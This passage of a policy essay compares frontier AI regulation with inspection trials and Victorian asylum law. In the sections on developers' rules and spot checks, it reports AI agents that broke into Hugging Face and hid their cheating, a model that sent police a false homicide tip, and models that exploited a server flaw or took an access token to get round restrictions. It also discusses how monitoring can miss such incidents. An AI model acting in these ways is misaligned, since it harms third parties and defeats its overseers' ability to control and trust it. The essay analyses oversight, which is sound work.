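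The comparison group also bears on the case for a register with published rules. Clinics in these markets needed licences like everyone else, and the government had published the new standards for the whole country in March 2016, but their average score did not change. Facilities also improved about as much without posted grades as with them. This suggests that publicity without inspection would have achieved little in these counties, though journalists and rival companies watch AI developers far more closely than anyone watches a village clinic.

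It is less clear how much the threat of closure added, because the trial combined inspections and sanctions in every treated market. Officials took an average of 70 days to enforce closures that were supposed to take one day. Most closures were for missing licences rather than dangerous care, and new or reopened clinics replaced many of the ones that shut. Yet 87 per cent of the improvement came from facilities that stayed open. Perhaps owners feared closure more than they needed to, or wanted to keep up with competitors.

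The project was also small. It selected twelve inspectors, but absences left an average of six at work for about 900 facilities, close to the Lunacy Commission's six for 949 institutions. The figures Bedoya and colleagues give suggest that the programme cost roughly $300 a facility. The project chose its inspectors carefully and checked their work, so an ordinary inspectorate might do worse.

### Inspections of Californian workplaces

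Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared injuries at 409 of these firms with injuries at 409 similar firms that the regulator had not chosen.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. If both estimates are right, the average remaining injury cost about 18 per cent less, which suggests that serious injuries fell by more than minor ones. Levine put the saving in medical costs and lost earnings at very roughly $230,000 per inspection over five years.

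Inspection did not seem to harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. The sales estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm, as they are compatible with anything from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise.

Cal/OSHA chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they matched each inspected firm with another from the same industry and region. The Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely. Firms in both groups knew they might be inspected, so the study measures the effect of an inspection beyond the effect of the threat. Firms in a system with no inspectors would presumably do worse than the comparison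 group.

### Why trials say little about rare disasters

Neither study measured anything like the theft of a frontier model. The Kenyan trial measured precautions and had no data on infections or deaths. The Californian study counted injuries, which are common enough to show a clear pattern across 818 firms.

Catastrophes are too rare for a trial to test whether inspections prevent them. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, so the world can expect one a decade. If inspections reduced the risk by 9.4 per cent, as they did for injuries in California, a trial would need about 3,200 catastrophes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If inspections halved the risk, the trial would still need about 70.

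Researchers could instead measure precautions, as the Kenyan trial did. They could check whether inspected developers give fewer people access to their weights, or isolate agents better during tests. They would still have to show that these precautions prevent disasters. That is easier for limits on access, since a thief clearly has a harder job if 20 people can copy the weights than if 2,000 can. It is much harder for tests of whether a model would try to escape human control, since nobody has a long record of such cases to check the tests against.

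Near misses could also be counted, but the counts can be misleading. Levine and colleagues used insurance claims rather than firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise even when the workplace gets safer. If an AI regulator began inspecting developers and incident reports doubled, it would be hard to tell whether the developers had become more dangerous or were reporting incidents more honestly.

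### Who could inspect an AI developer now

An AI inspectorate would have far fewer places to visit than the Commissioners in Lunacy did. There are perhaps fifteen frontier developers, so a staff of 60 could keep four people at each one all year. It would be harder to find inspectors who understand the work and to give them a right of access to it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, is one of the better-equipped candidates. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested several models before release with the developers' agreement, but it has no statutory power to enter a company's offices or demand a model.

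The American equivalent, CAISI, started with much less. In 2024 Congress provided $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would rent the chips for the example training run for about four days and leave nothing for salaries. Testing a model costs far less than training one, but OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI examine every leading American model before release, which would need a bigger budget. The NSA is much larger and has its own hackers, but under Executive Order 14409 it tests only for cyber abilities and sees only the models that developers choose to show it.

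The European Union comes closest to combining a register with inspection. Its AI Act of 2024 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, including through its source code. The Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $365,000 for staying off New York's register for a year. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

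The European system still has two weak points in dealing with the risks that worry supporters of licensing. Its rules for these models cover developers that put them on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may not be covered. The rules also include no express right to enter a data centre. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on things other than enforcement.

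| Body | Right to enter premises | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's register office | None in section 1428 | None in section 1428 | None in section 1428 |
| CAISI | None | By agreement | None |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | None | By agreement, for up to 30 days | None under the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement | None |
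| EU AI Office and Commission | None expressly | Uncertain for models used only internally | Can withdraw a model from the EU market |
| Department in the Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, reportedly | Yes, reportedly | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a strong power to suspend a model but leave most of the checking to auditors and verifiers outside the government. The Commissioners in Lunacy had nearly the opposite problem outside London, where they could inspect a licensed house but needed the magistrates to close it. Under either arrangement, whoever finds a danger has to convince someone else to act.

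Staffing would be difficult for any of these bodies. The 1845 Act paid a Commissioner nearly nineteen times as much as a junior clerk, to attract people who could earn well in private practice. Most American civil servants are on a pay scale that stops at about $200,000, and an experienced AI researcher can earn several times that in industry. A regulator could borrow staff from developers, but those staff might be reluctant to report a company they hoped to return to.

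Some inspectors could be security engineers rather than leading researchers. With a checklist like the Kenyan one, they could find out who can copy the weights, whether the logs would reveal a theft, and whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet. An inspector who had checked the test environment before OpenAI's safety exercise might have found the hole its agents used to reach Hugging Face. Judging the model itself is much harder. Those agents tried to hide their cheating, so an inspector could not simply trust the records they left.

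Inspectors would also have to act quickly. The example training run takes 58 days. If an AI regulator took 70 days to enforce a closure, as Kenyan officials did, the run would finish 12 days before the closure was enforced.

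## Whether institutions keep the safety rules they write

An inspector who visits an AI developer needs a standard to judge it by. In the United States, that standard is mostly the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. How well these rules protect people depends on who writes them, who approves them and what happens when somebody breaks them.

### How asylum law treated written rules

The 1845 Act required hospitals to print their regulations, but it does not seem to have required anyone to approve them. Its requirements for county asylums were stricter, since their rules had to be submitted to the Home Secretary.

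The 1890 Act also required newly registered hospitals to have their regulations approved. Under section 231 in the Irish Statute Book, the hospital's managing committee wrote the regulations, and a Secretary of State had to approve them before the hospital could get the complete certificate it needed to go on keeping lunatics. A committee that submitted empty rules therefore risked losing its patients. An 1891 amendment let hospitals alter their regulations, again with the Secretary of State's approval, so a committee could not relax approved rules on its own.

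Enforcement was weaker. Section 232, also in the Irish Statute Book, required hospitals to observe their regulations, but the superintendent's £20 penalty applied only to failing to send the Commissioners a copy and hang another in the visitors' room. A superintendent who did both but ignored the rules faced no penalty under this section. To deal with real neglect, the Commissioners had to start the slow closure procedure.

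Displaying the rules still had some value, because visitors could compare them with what they saw. A woman visiting her brother could read what the hospital promised about restraint and then check his wrists for marks. An AI developer's framework is available online, but hardly anyone outside the company can watch its tests. Outsiders usually learn of a broken promise only when the company publishes something that reveals it, or when a model affects someone else's computer.

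| Institution | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | What happens if it breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 1845 | The hospital | Apparently nobody | Commissioners could complain |
| County asylum, 1845 | Committee of magistrates | Home Secretary | Mostly left to the magistrates |
| Licensed house, from 1853 | Commissioners | Secretary of State | Could lose its licence, but rarely did |
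| Hospital, 1890 | Managing committee | Secretary of State | Warning, then possible closure |
| Developer under California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Large developer under the FRONTIER Act bill | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Nobody | Up to $1 million a day |

SB 53 is stricter than section 232 in one way, because it punishes a developer for breaking its own safety rules as well as for failing to publish them. However, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, in less than half an hour, so the penalty's effect depends largely on how many violations a court would count.

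### Developers that loosened their own rules

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accuses the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of weakening or sidestepping their safety promises in the past two years, and gives examples from each company.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not add much to the overall risk. The next month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that if careful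 developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.

Google had promised governments that it would publish safety reports on significant new models, but it published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Google explained the delay by saying that the early release was experimental.

Changing a rule openly is better than breaking it, and a company may discover that an old rule was a bad one. Anthropic's argument about stopping alone is also serious, since a single company's pause would not stop its rivals. But a rule that a developer can rewrite just before it becomes inconvenient does little to restrain it. SB 53 does little to prevent such rewriting. As the National Law Review explains, a developer has to review its framework every year and publish an updated version within 30 days of a material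 change. It does not need anyone else to agree to the change, whereas a hospital did after 1891.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation that a developer had broken it came within weeks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models in that class, in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid what they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

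OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, so in its view the safeguards did not apply.

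The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, which made it hard to be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

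OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant by the rule. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether its own model met the condition, using tests it conceded were only a stand-in for a proper measure of autonomy. An official who had to approve the framework could have asked what the sentence meant before billions of dollars depended on the answer.

Because both documents were public, The Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report and make its accusation within about a week. After that it could only wait, because it had no right to sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, thought companies had to do very little to comply with the law, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be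 honest about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted more forcefully after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which accused it of possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The letter quoted reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data when several fast evaluations ran at once. If these allegations are true, OpenAI had monitoring but did not always use it.

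Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers at about the same time.

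In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. In California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the claims as public nuisance and deception about safety. Both grounds are much older and broader than a breach of SB 53, and there seems to have been no fine under SB 53 by early December.

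A company that advertises a safeguard and does not use it can face a lawsuit for deception even without a special AI law, which gives written rules some extra force. Such a claim does not help against a developer that promised very little. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations against OpenAI are true.

Official figures will not show how often developers break their rules, at least for now. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents starting 1 January 2027. The figures will be anonymous, so readers will not be able to match an incident to the framework that should have prevented it.

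### A false murder tip and the instructions that allowed it

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. It provides some of the best available evidence on whether a developer's written procedures catch a problem, though the procedures were instructions for particular tests, not the company's safety framework.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to remember someone near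 the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The instructions covered several ways a model might cause trouble on a website, but not this one. The model arguably obeyed every rule, so an auditor who only compared its actions with its instructions might have passed it.

Anthropic's own checks found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the company told the police on 7 or 8 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about it until then. They found it in the website's records, where the spam filter had kept it from reaching a detective on the murder investigation.

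A legal reporting deadline would not have helped much. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. One false tip is probably not serious enough to count under either. Both deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the 72 days in which nobody at Anthropic noticed it.

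Better instructions would not have prevented every incident in the report. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases like these, where the model works around a restriction when it should stop. A longer list of forbidden actions might have stopped the murder tip, but it is less useful against a model that treats a barrier as part of the problem to solve.

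Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

### Why spot checks would miss most of this

The October report followed a more serious one. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment stayed connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which it began doing only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

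The yearly audits that several laws and proposals rely on could easily miss events this rare. If the three break-ins happened in one run each, an auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,000 records at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic's full review did better, but it covered only cybersecurity tests. Claude had sent the false murder tip in a different kind of test 12 days before Anthropic published the results, and nobody found it for another two months.

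Software can watch every run, which no auditor could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitoring program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An auditor could then do the much simpler job of checking whether the program was running and what staff did when it raised an alarm.

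Developers have sometimes gone further than their own rules required. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. The company's policy did not yet require such an assessment, but they did one as practice for when it did, and published it with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. After the break-ins, Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

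These steps count in favour of self-written rules, but they depended on the company's willingness to take them. Google had a similar incident in May 2026, when its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test. Google did not disclose it until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to a press report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

### How good the frameworks are on paper

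Even a developer that kept every promise might have promised too little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

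A low score does not prove that a company is dangerous, because the criteria give credit for written detail and a developer may do sensible things that it never wrote down. Someone who thinks aviation or nuclear power is a poor model for AI would also choose different criteria. The 52 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, because it means each company could improve a lot by adopting what its rivals had already agreed to do.

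### Whether the government should set a minimum

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the federal government set that minimum. Developers would still write their own frameworks, which would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, a developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests are good enough and what results would force it to act. A regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise those standards regularly, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

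Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework, and separately whether the framework met the federal minimum. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never let them take over judging whether frameworks are adequate. The plan would apply to any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It would therefore cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's register would not include.

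ARI thinks that if the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, the developer should stop development or deployment until they settle the dispute. This provision goes further than the phrase "minimum standards" suggests, because a regulator that can stop a training run by disputing a precaution has much of the power of a licensing office, although the developer would not need its permission to start.

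People who defend self-written rules reply that any fixed standard would be out of date within months. Dean Ball makes a similar point about regulators in his case for private certification. Anthropic's behaviour after the break-ins gives the point some support, since the company added new monitoring while the states were still investigating OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the first minimum requirements and would then review them once a year. A developer might release several new models between reviews.

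ARI accepts that standard-setting may be too slow for some dangers, and would let senior officials issue emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. But the objection applies to some standards much more than others. A rule that developers must ask a model a set of 200 questions about nerve agents could be useless within a year, because the next model might be dangerous in a way the questions do not cover. A rule that someone must be alerted when a model under test unexpectedly reaches the internet would have made sense in 2024 and still does. It would also have directly addressed the fault behind Anthropic's break-ins.

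A company that can add a safeguard within a week can also drop it that quickly. ARI's rule against lowering the margin of safety is meant to prevent this. The rule might be difficult to apply, because nobody can measure exactly how replacing an old test with a better one changes the margin, and a cautious regulator might keep both tests.

### Testing ARI's claim against the FRONTIER Act

ARI's case rests on its statement that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is wrong as a statement about all laws, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The American licensing proposals would also let a regulator refuse a licence to a developer whose precautions were too weak. ARI presumably meant American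 laws and bills that do not require a licence. Of these, the FRONTIER Act is the hardest to reconcile with its claim.

Two provisions in the House of Representatives text look like a duty to have an adequate framework. Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks, and under section 5, licensed verifiers must judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are adequate.

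Section 3(b) is weaker than it looks because the minimum requirements must address the subjects in section 4(a), which mostly requires a developer to describe its practices. For example, a framework must explain how the developer secures its weights, but section 4(a) does not set a level of security. The Under Secretary could write regulations that set demanding standards or that require only longer descriptions.

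The drafting also leaves unclear whether a framework must meet the federal minimum requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says it must, but section 4(a) does not expressly say so, and the fine of up to $1 million a day is for violating section 4. A developer whose framework covered every subject in section 4(a) but fell below the federal minimum could argue that it owed nothing. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

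The verifiers come closer to what ARI wants. They must test adequacy by weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, and must report within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check whether a developer has made the recommended corrections. Developers must publish each regular assessment within 30 days, with redactions that officials can challenge.

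The bill has no penalty for failing the test. Under section 5(p), a developer can be fined for not hiring a verifier, refusing it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting something important. But it could receive an unfavourable assessment every six months and pay no fine, as long as it answered each one on time and published them all. Unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order, the developer would face only bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit in which the victims' lawyers cited the assessments.

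So ARI is nearly right about this bill. The bill would require an outsider to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate, but it would not clearly require those developers to fix inadequate ones. Other large developers would not face even that judgement, because their yearly audit checks only whether they followed the rules they wrote.

The Under Secretary's regulations could close most of these gaps by making some corrections compulsory and setting real minimum levels. That relies heavily on one official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post with a single line in its list of definitions. If the Secretary of Commerce were slow to fill it, nobody would write the minimum requirements or license the verifiers, and developers would go on publishing whatever rules they chose.

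## Whether a doctor living on site made institutions safer

Having a doctor on site did not prevent mistreatment at Bethlem. Written rules protect people only if somebody notices when staff break them, and a resident doctor seems well placed to notice. Bethlem was exempt from the 1845 Act, but it had printed rules and a medical man living in the building. Women still slept naked on straw in its basement, and every doctor in the hospital denied knowing about it.

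### How Bethlem was run

The inquiry began with complaints about the treatment of one patient, whom the Commissioners in Lunacy call Miss A. M. Four Commissioners visited the hospital on 7 July 1851. By December they had taken evidence from 27 witnesses, including nurses, former patients and the treasurer, and in February 1852 they sent their report to the Home Secretary.

Neither poverty nor unusually difficult patients can explain much of what they found. Bethlem took in about £20,400 a year for roughly 400 patients. More than half of them were on its "curable" list, which excluded people who had been insane for over a year or who had epilepsy or paralysis.

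More than 300 governors were nominally in charge. A sub-committee of seven met at the hospital each week, but sometimes only the treasurer came, and he acted for the whole sub-committee. He also chose the attendants and could dismiss them. The Commissioners compared him to a managing director. The treasurer toured the wards about once a fortnight and never at night. An attendant always went with the visiting governors, so patients had no chance to complain in private.

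Two visiting physicians, Edward Monro and Sir Alexander Morison, each came four days a week. They said their visits lasted between one and three hours, though another witness thought it was nearer one. William Wood, the resident apothecary, lived in the hospital and did most of the treatment. *Bethlem Hospital*, the 1852 journal article that reported the first rumours of the inquiry, treats his successor's post as a higher grade of the same job. Wood would therefore probably have met the 1845 requirement for a resident medical officer, if it had applied.

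| Task | Printed rules | Practice in 1851 | Plan after the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients | Visiting physicians | Mostly the apothecary | Resident physician |
| Choosing wards and work for female patients | Physicians, or the apothecary in their absence | Matron alone | Resident physician |
| Checking wards at night | Apothecary, occasionally | Rare, especially on the women's side | Matron, frequently |
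| Keeping case records | Apothecary, every week for curable patients | Brief notes at admission and discharge | Resident physician |

### The women in the basement

Miss A. M. entered Bethlem in October 1850 with no wounds or sores. After about two weeks the matron, Henrietta Hunter, moved her to the basement ward for "dirty" and violent patients without consulting a doctor. About fifteen women there slept in troughs of loose straw, with a blanket under them and nothing on their bodies. When A. M.'s sister took her away in late December, her back was covered in sores, her legs were swollen and a surgeon doubted that she would live another day.

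Two days later she reached the Northampton asylum, where the medical superintendent, P. R. Nesbitt, gave her a comfortable bed, clean linen, medicine and plenty of food. She was out of bed within three weeks and went home completely well in less than six months. The contrast between the two hospitals is striking, but she was one patient, and she might have begun to recover around then anyway.

Another woman, Miss H. H., spent only two weeks in Bethlem, in April 1851. Her father could not see her because the hospital kept relatives away for the first month. When he wrote to ask about her, Wood replied that she was probably dying and that the hospital was discharging her. She died three days later. The doctors who examined her body certified that no injury had hastened her death. Witnesses disagreed about how ill she had been on arrival, and nobody could settle the matter from the case-book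 because the only treatment it recorded was an enema the day before she left.

The nurses knew how these women slept, but the treasurer, both physicians, Wood and the matron all said they did not. *Bethlem Hospital In 1852*, a very hostile journal article on the affair, finds Wood's denial hard to believe, because he had lived in the hospital for seven years and was supposed to go round the wards every day. If he was telling the truth, he had lived for years in the same building as a nightly abuse and had never seen it.

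The same article quotes the Commissioners' annual report for 1850, which describes a deception similar to Bethlem's at St Luke's, the other old London hospital. Staff there put sheets on certain straw beds in the daytime and took them off at night, without the knowledge of the resident medical officers or the visiting physicians. This happened even though St Luke's had more than one doctor living on site and was open to the Commissioners' inspections.

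### Why Wood did not stop it

Wood said he had too much to do, and a calculation of his hours supports this. Spending one minute with each of 396 patients would have taken him more than six and a half hours a day. The rules also required a weekly record for every curable patient. At five minutes each, the records for about 210 curable patients would have taken another seventeen and a half hours a week. He also had to dispense the medicines and look after the inmates of another institution that the same governors ran.

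Wood also lacked authority. In 1849 the treasurer told the matron that she could decide where the female patients lived and what they did each day. He did this orally and did not report it to the committee. From then on, Wood could make suggestions about these matters, but the matron could reject them. She kept notes of what she saw on her daily rounds, but did not pass them to any doctor because she did not think it was her job. A head of safety at an AI developer would be in a similar position if the chief executive could reassign half of the job in a conversation.

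The rulebook made this confusion worse. Some of its rules were obsolete, the treasurer had changed others without recording the changes, and the Commissioners concluded that the staff did not properly understand the rest. Nobody knew for certain whether Wood or the steward was responsible for making sure patients had enough bedding.

But these excuses do not fully explain Wood's neglect. The printed rules required him to visit the wards occasionally after patients had gone to bed, and nothing suggests that the treasurer stopped him. A single visit to the basement at bedtime could have revealed the straw. The Commissioners thought that his neglect was partly, "but not altogether", the result of doing the physicians' work as well as his own, which seems fair. His case shows that a doctor who lives on site may not look for problems, and may not be able to fix the ones he finds.

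### What the Commissioners wanted and how the governors replied

The Commissioners recommended at least two resident medical officers. One would have "paramount authority" inside the hospital, including over the matron, attendants and other medical staff, and would be responsible for everything that happened there. They wanted to end the system of visiting physicians, which they thought encouraged carelessness because nobody could tell who was at fault. They also called for proper infirmaries, complete records and revised rules that would be enforced.

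The governors answered in November 1852, in a document of about 170 pages. Their best argument was about procedure, and even *Bethlem Hospital In 1852*, which summarises the document with very little sympathy, accepts that they had a point. The Commissioners had examined witnesses in private and asked leading questions, and the people they accused could not hear the evidence or cross-examine anyone. The Commissioners had invited the governors to make a statement, but the governors declined because they did not know what the charges were.

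The governors did less well on the facts. They argued that five bad cases proved little about a hospital that admitted some 340 patients a year. That is a poor answer to the charge about the straw, which was the normal arrangement for about fifteen women, whether or not any of them complained. It would be a good answer only if the charge were that a few attendants had lost their tempers. The governors also said infirmaries were unnecessary, then announced that new ones were nearly finished. They defended the treasurer for giving the matron control over the female patients, although their own revised rules now forbade her to move a patient between galleries without the resident physician's permission.

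Monro's defence helps explain why the visiting physicians missed so much. He thought a physician should supervise treatment in general terms and leave the details to junior officers, and that close attention to "minute particulars" had never been part of the job. The governors replied that no doctor could supervise a hospital without knowing what ordinarily went on in it. Morison answered the charges more carefully, saying that he kept his own case notes and had been out of town for most of Miss H. H.'s stay.

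### The new resident physician

Bethlem's governors appointed Charles Hood, then under thirty, as resident physician and superintendent in 1852. According to *Bethlem Hospital*, the post paid £700 a year plus a furnished house and coal, and was worth about £1,000 with teaching fees. Hood could not treat private patients or have any connection with another asylum. He had full control over treatment and every other officer, attendant and servant in the hospital.

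In other respects the resident doctor remained the governors' employee. He could not spend a night away without written permission from the president or treasurer, who also had to approve his substitute. The journal described this rule as demeaning, but it ensured that somebody competent was always in the building, which was the point of having a resident.

The journal's other, more serious complaint was that Hood had too much work. He had to visit every part of the hospital daily, examine each new patient, inspect the food, keep detailed case-books, investigate complaints, direct post-mortems, write to relatives and give lectures. The writer thought this was enough work for four resident doctors, and that no salary could enable one man to do it. The governors had fixed the problem of authority by giving one person control, but they risked repeating the problem of overwork.

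Parliament ended the hospital's exemption soon afterwards. Lord St Leonards, a former Lord Chancellor, introduced the change in February 1853. Hansard's *HL Deb 10 February 1853 vol 124 cc5-7* records that he refused to criticise anyone named in the reports, because the Commissioners had heard the evidence without those people present. But he thought outside checks would work well, and one of the governors had called the exemption unwise. By May, the governors had raised no objection, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 03 May 1853 vol 126 cc1025-9*. The new Act took effect on 1 November.

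It also gave every registered hospital new duties to tell outsiders when something went wrong. According to *The New Lunacy Act*, a superintendent who dismissed an attendant for misconduct had to tell the Commissioners why within a week or risk a £10 fine. If a patient died in a hospital, the coroner had to receive a statement of the cause within two days. The rule on deaths would not have helped Miss H. H., because Bethlem had sent her home to die.

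### Whether Hood made Bethlem safer

Many writers have thought that a doctor living on site made institutions safer. In their history of Bethlehem Hospital, Andrews, Briggs and colleagues list historians who describe a "transformation" or a "golden age" under Hood, and who credit him with removing restraints and introducing games and parties. According to *The Report of Bethlehem Hospital*, Hood's first annual report lists many improvements. The hospital hired more attendants and paid them better, appointed a head nurse, started fuller ward reports, and began building rooms for the sick. The matron now had orders to visit the women's wards frequently, both day and night.

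But too much changed at once to say how much of the improvement came from having a doctor in charge. The old medical officers, the matron and many attendants had left. The governors were meeting constantly, the newspapers had published the evidence, and inspectors were about to gain the right to visit. Any of these changes, or a new treasurer's rule requiring nightgowns, could have got the women out of the straw.

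Some of the improvement had also started earlier. Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *Developing domesticity in Victorian Bethlem* quotes the physicians' report for 1845, which mentions a library, billiards and card games. These were mostly for the better-off male patients, though, so the hospital could have provided them while women lay naked in the basement.

Cure rates are also weak evidence of whether a resident doctor made Bethlem safer. Hood calculated that 54 per cent of the curable patients admitted between 1846 and 1855 recovered, compared with 43 per cent over the century ending in 1855. But more than half of that decade came before his appointment, and *Statistics Of Insanity*, a journal article reviewing his figures, gives only the ten-year total. Bethlem also chose the patients most likely to recover. The reviewer knew of people who were acutely insane again within days of being discharged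 from hospitals as cured.

The death rate of 6.4 per cent is even harder to interpret, because Bethlem sent some patients home when they became seriously ill. Miss H. H. was presumably counted as an uncured discharge, so her death would not have appeared in the hospital's figures.

### What a powerful superintendent could hide

Bethlem had suffered because nobody was clearly responsible. The Commissioners' solution was dangerous because it put Hood in charge of both the care and most of the evidence about it. Under the new rules he managed the attendants, wrote or supervised the records, and investigated complaints. If Hood ordered an attendant to hit a patient, the patient would complain to Hood, who would also decide what went into the case-book.

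Medical authority had already failed to protect patients there. *Bethlem Hospital In 1852* describes James Norris, a patient whom the hospital kept fastened to an iron bar by his neck and body from 1804 until about 1814. The hospital's physician, an earlier Dr Monro, and the governors' committee had both approved the device, so giving Monro full authority would not have saved Norris.

A layman may have ended restraint at Bethlem. Peter Northall Laurie, one of the governors, told the Commissioners that the physicians had resisted giving it up until he threatened to publicise the matter. The physicians did not mention a threat and said they had reduced restraint gradually before stopping it. If Laurie was right, patients were better off because the doctors did not have final authority over its use.

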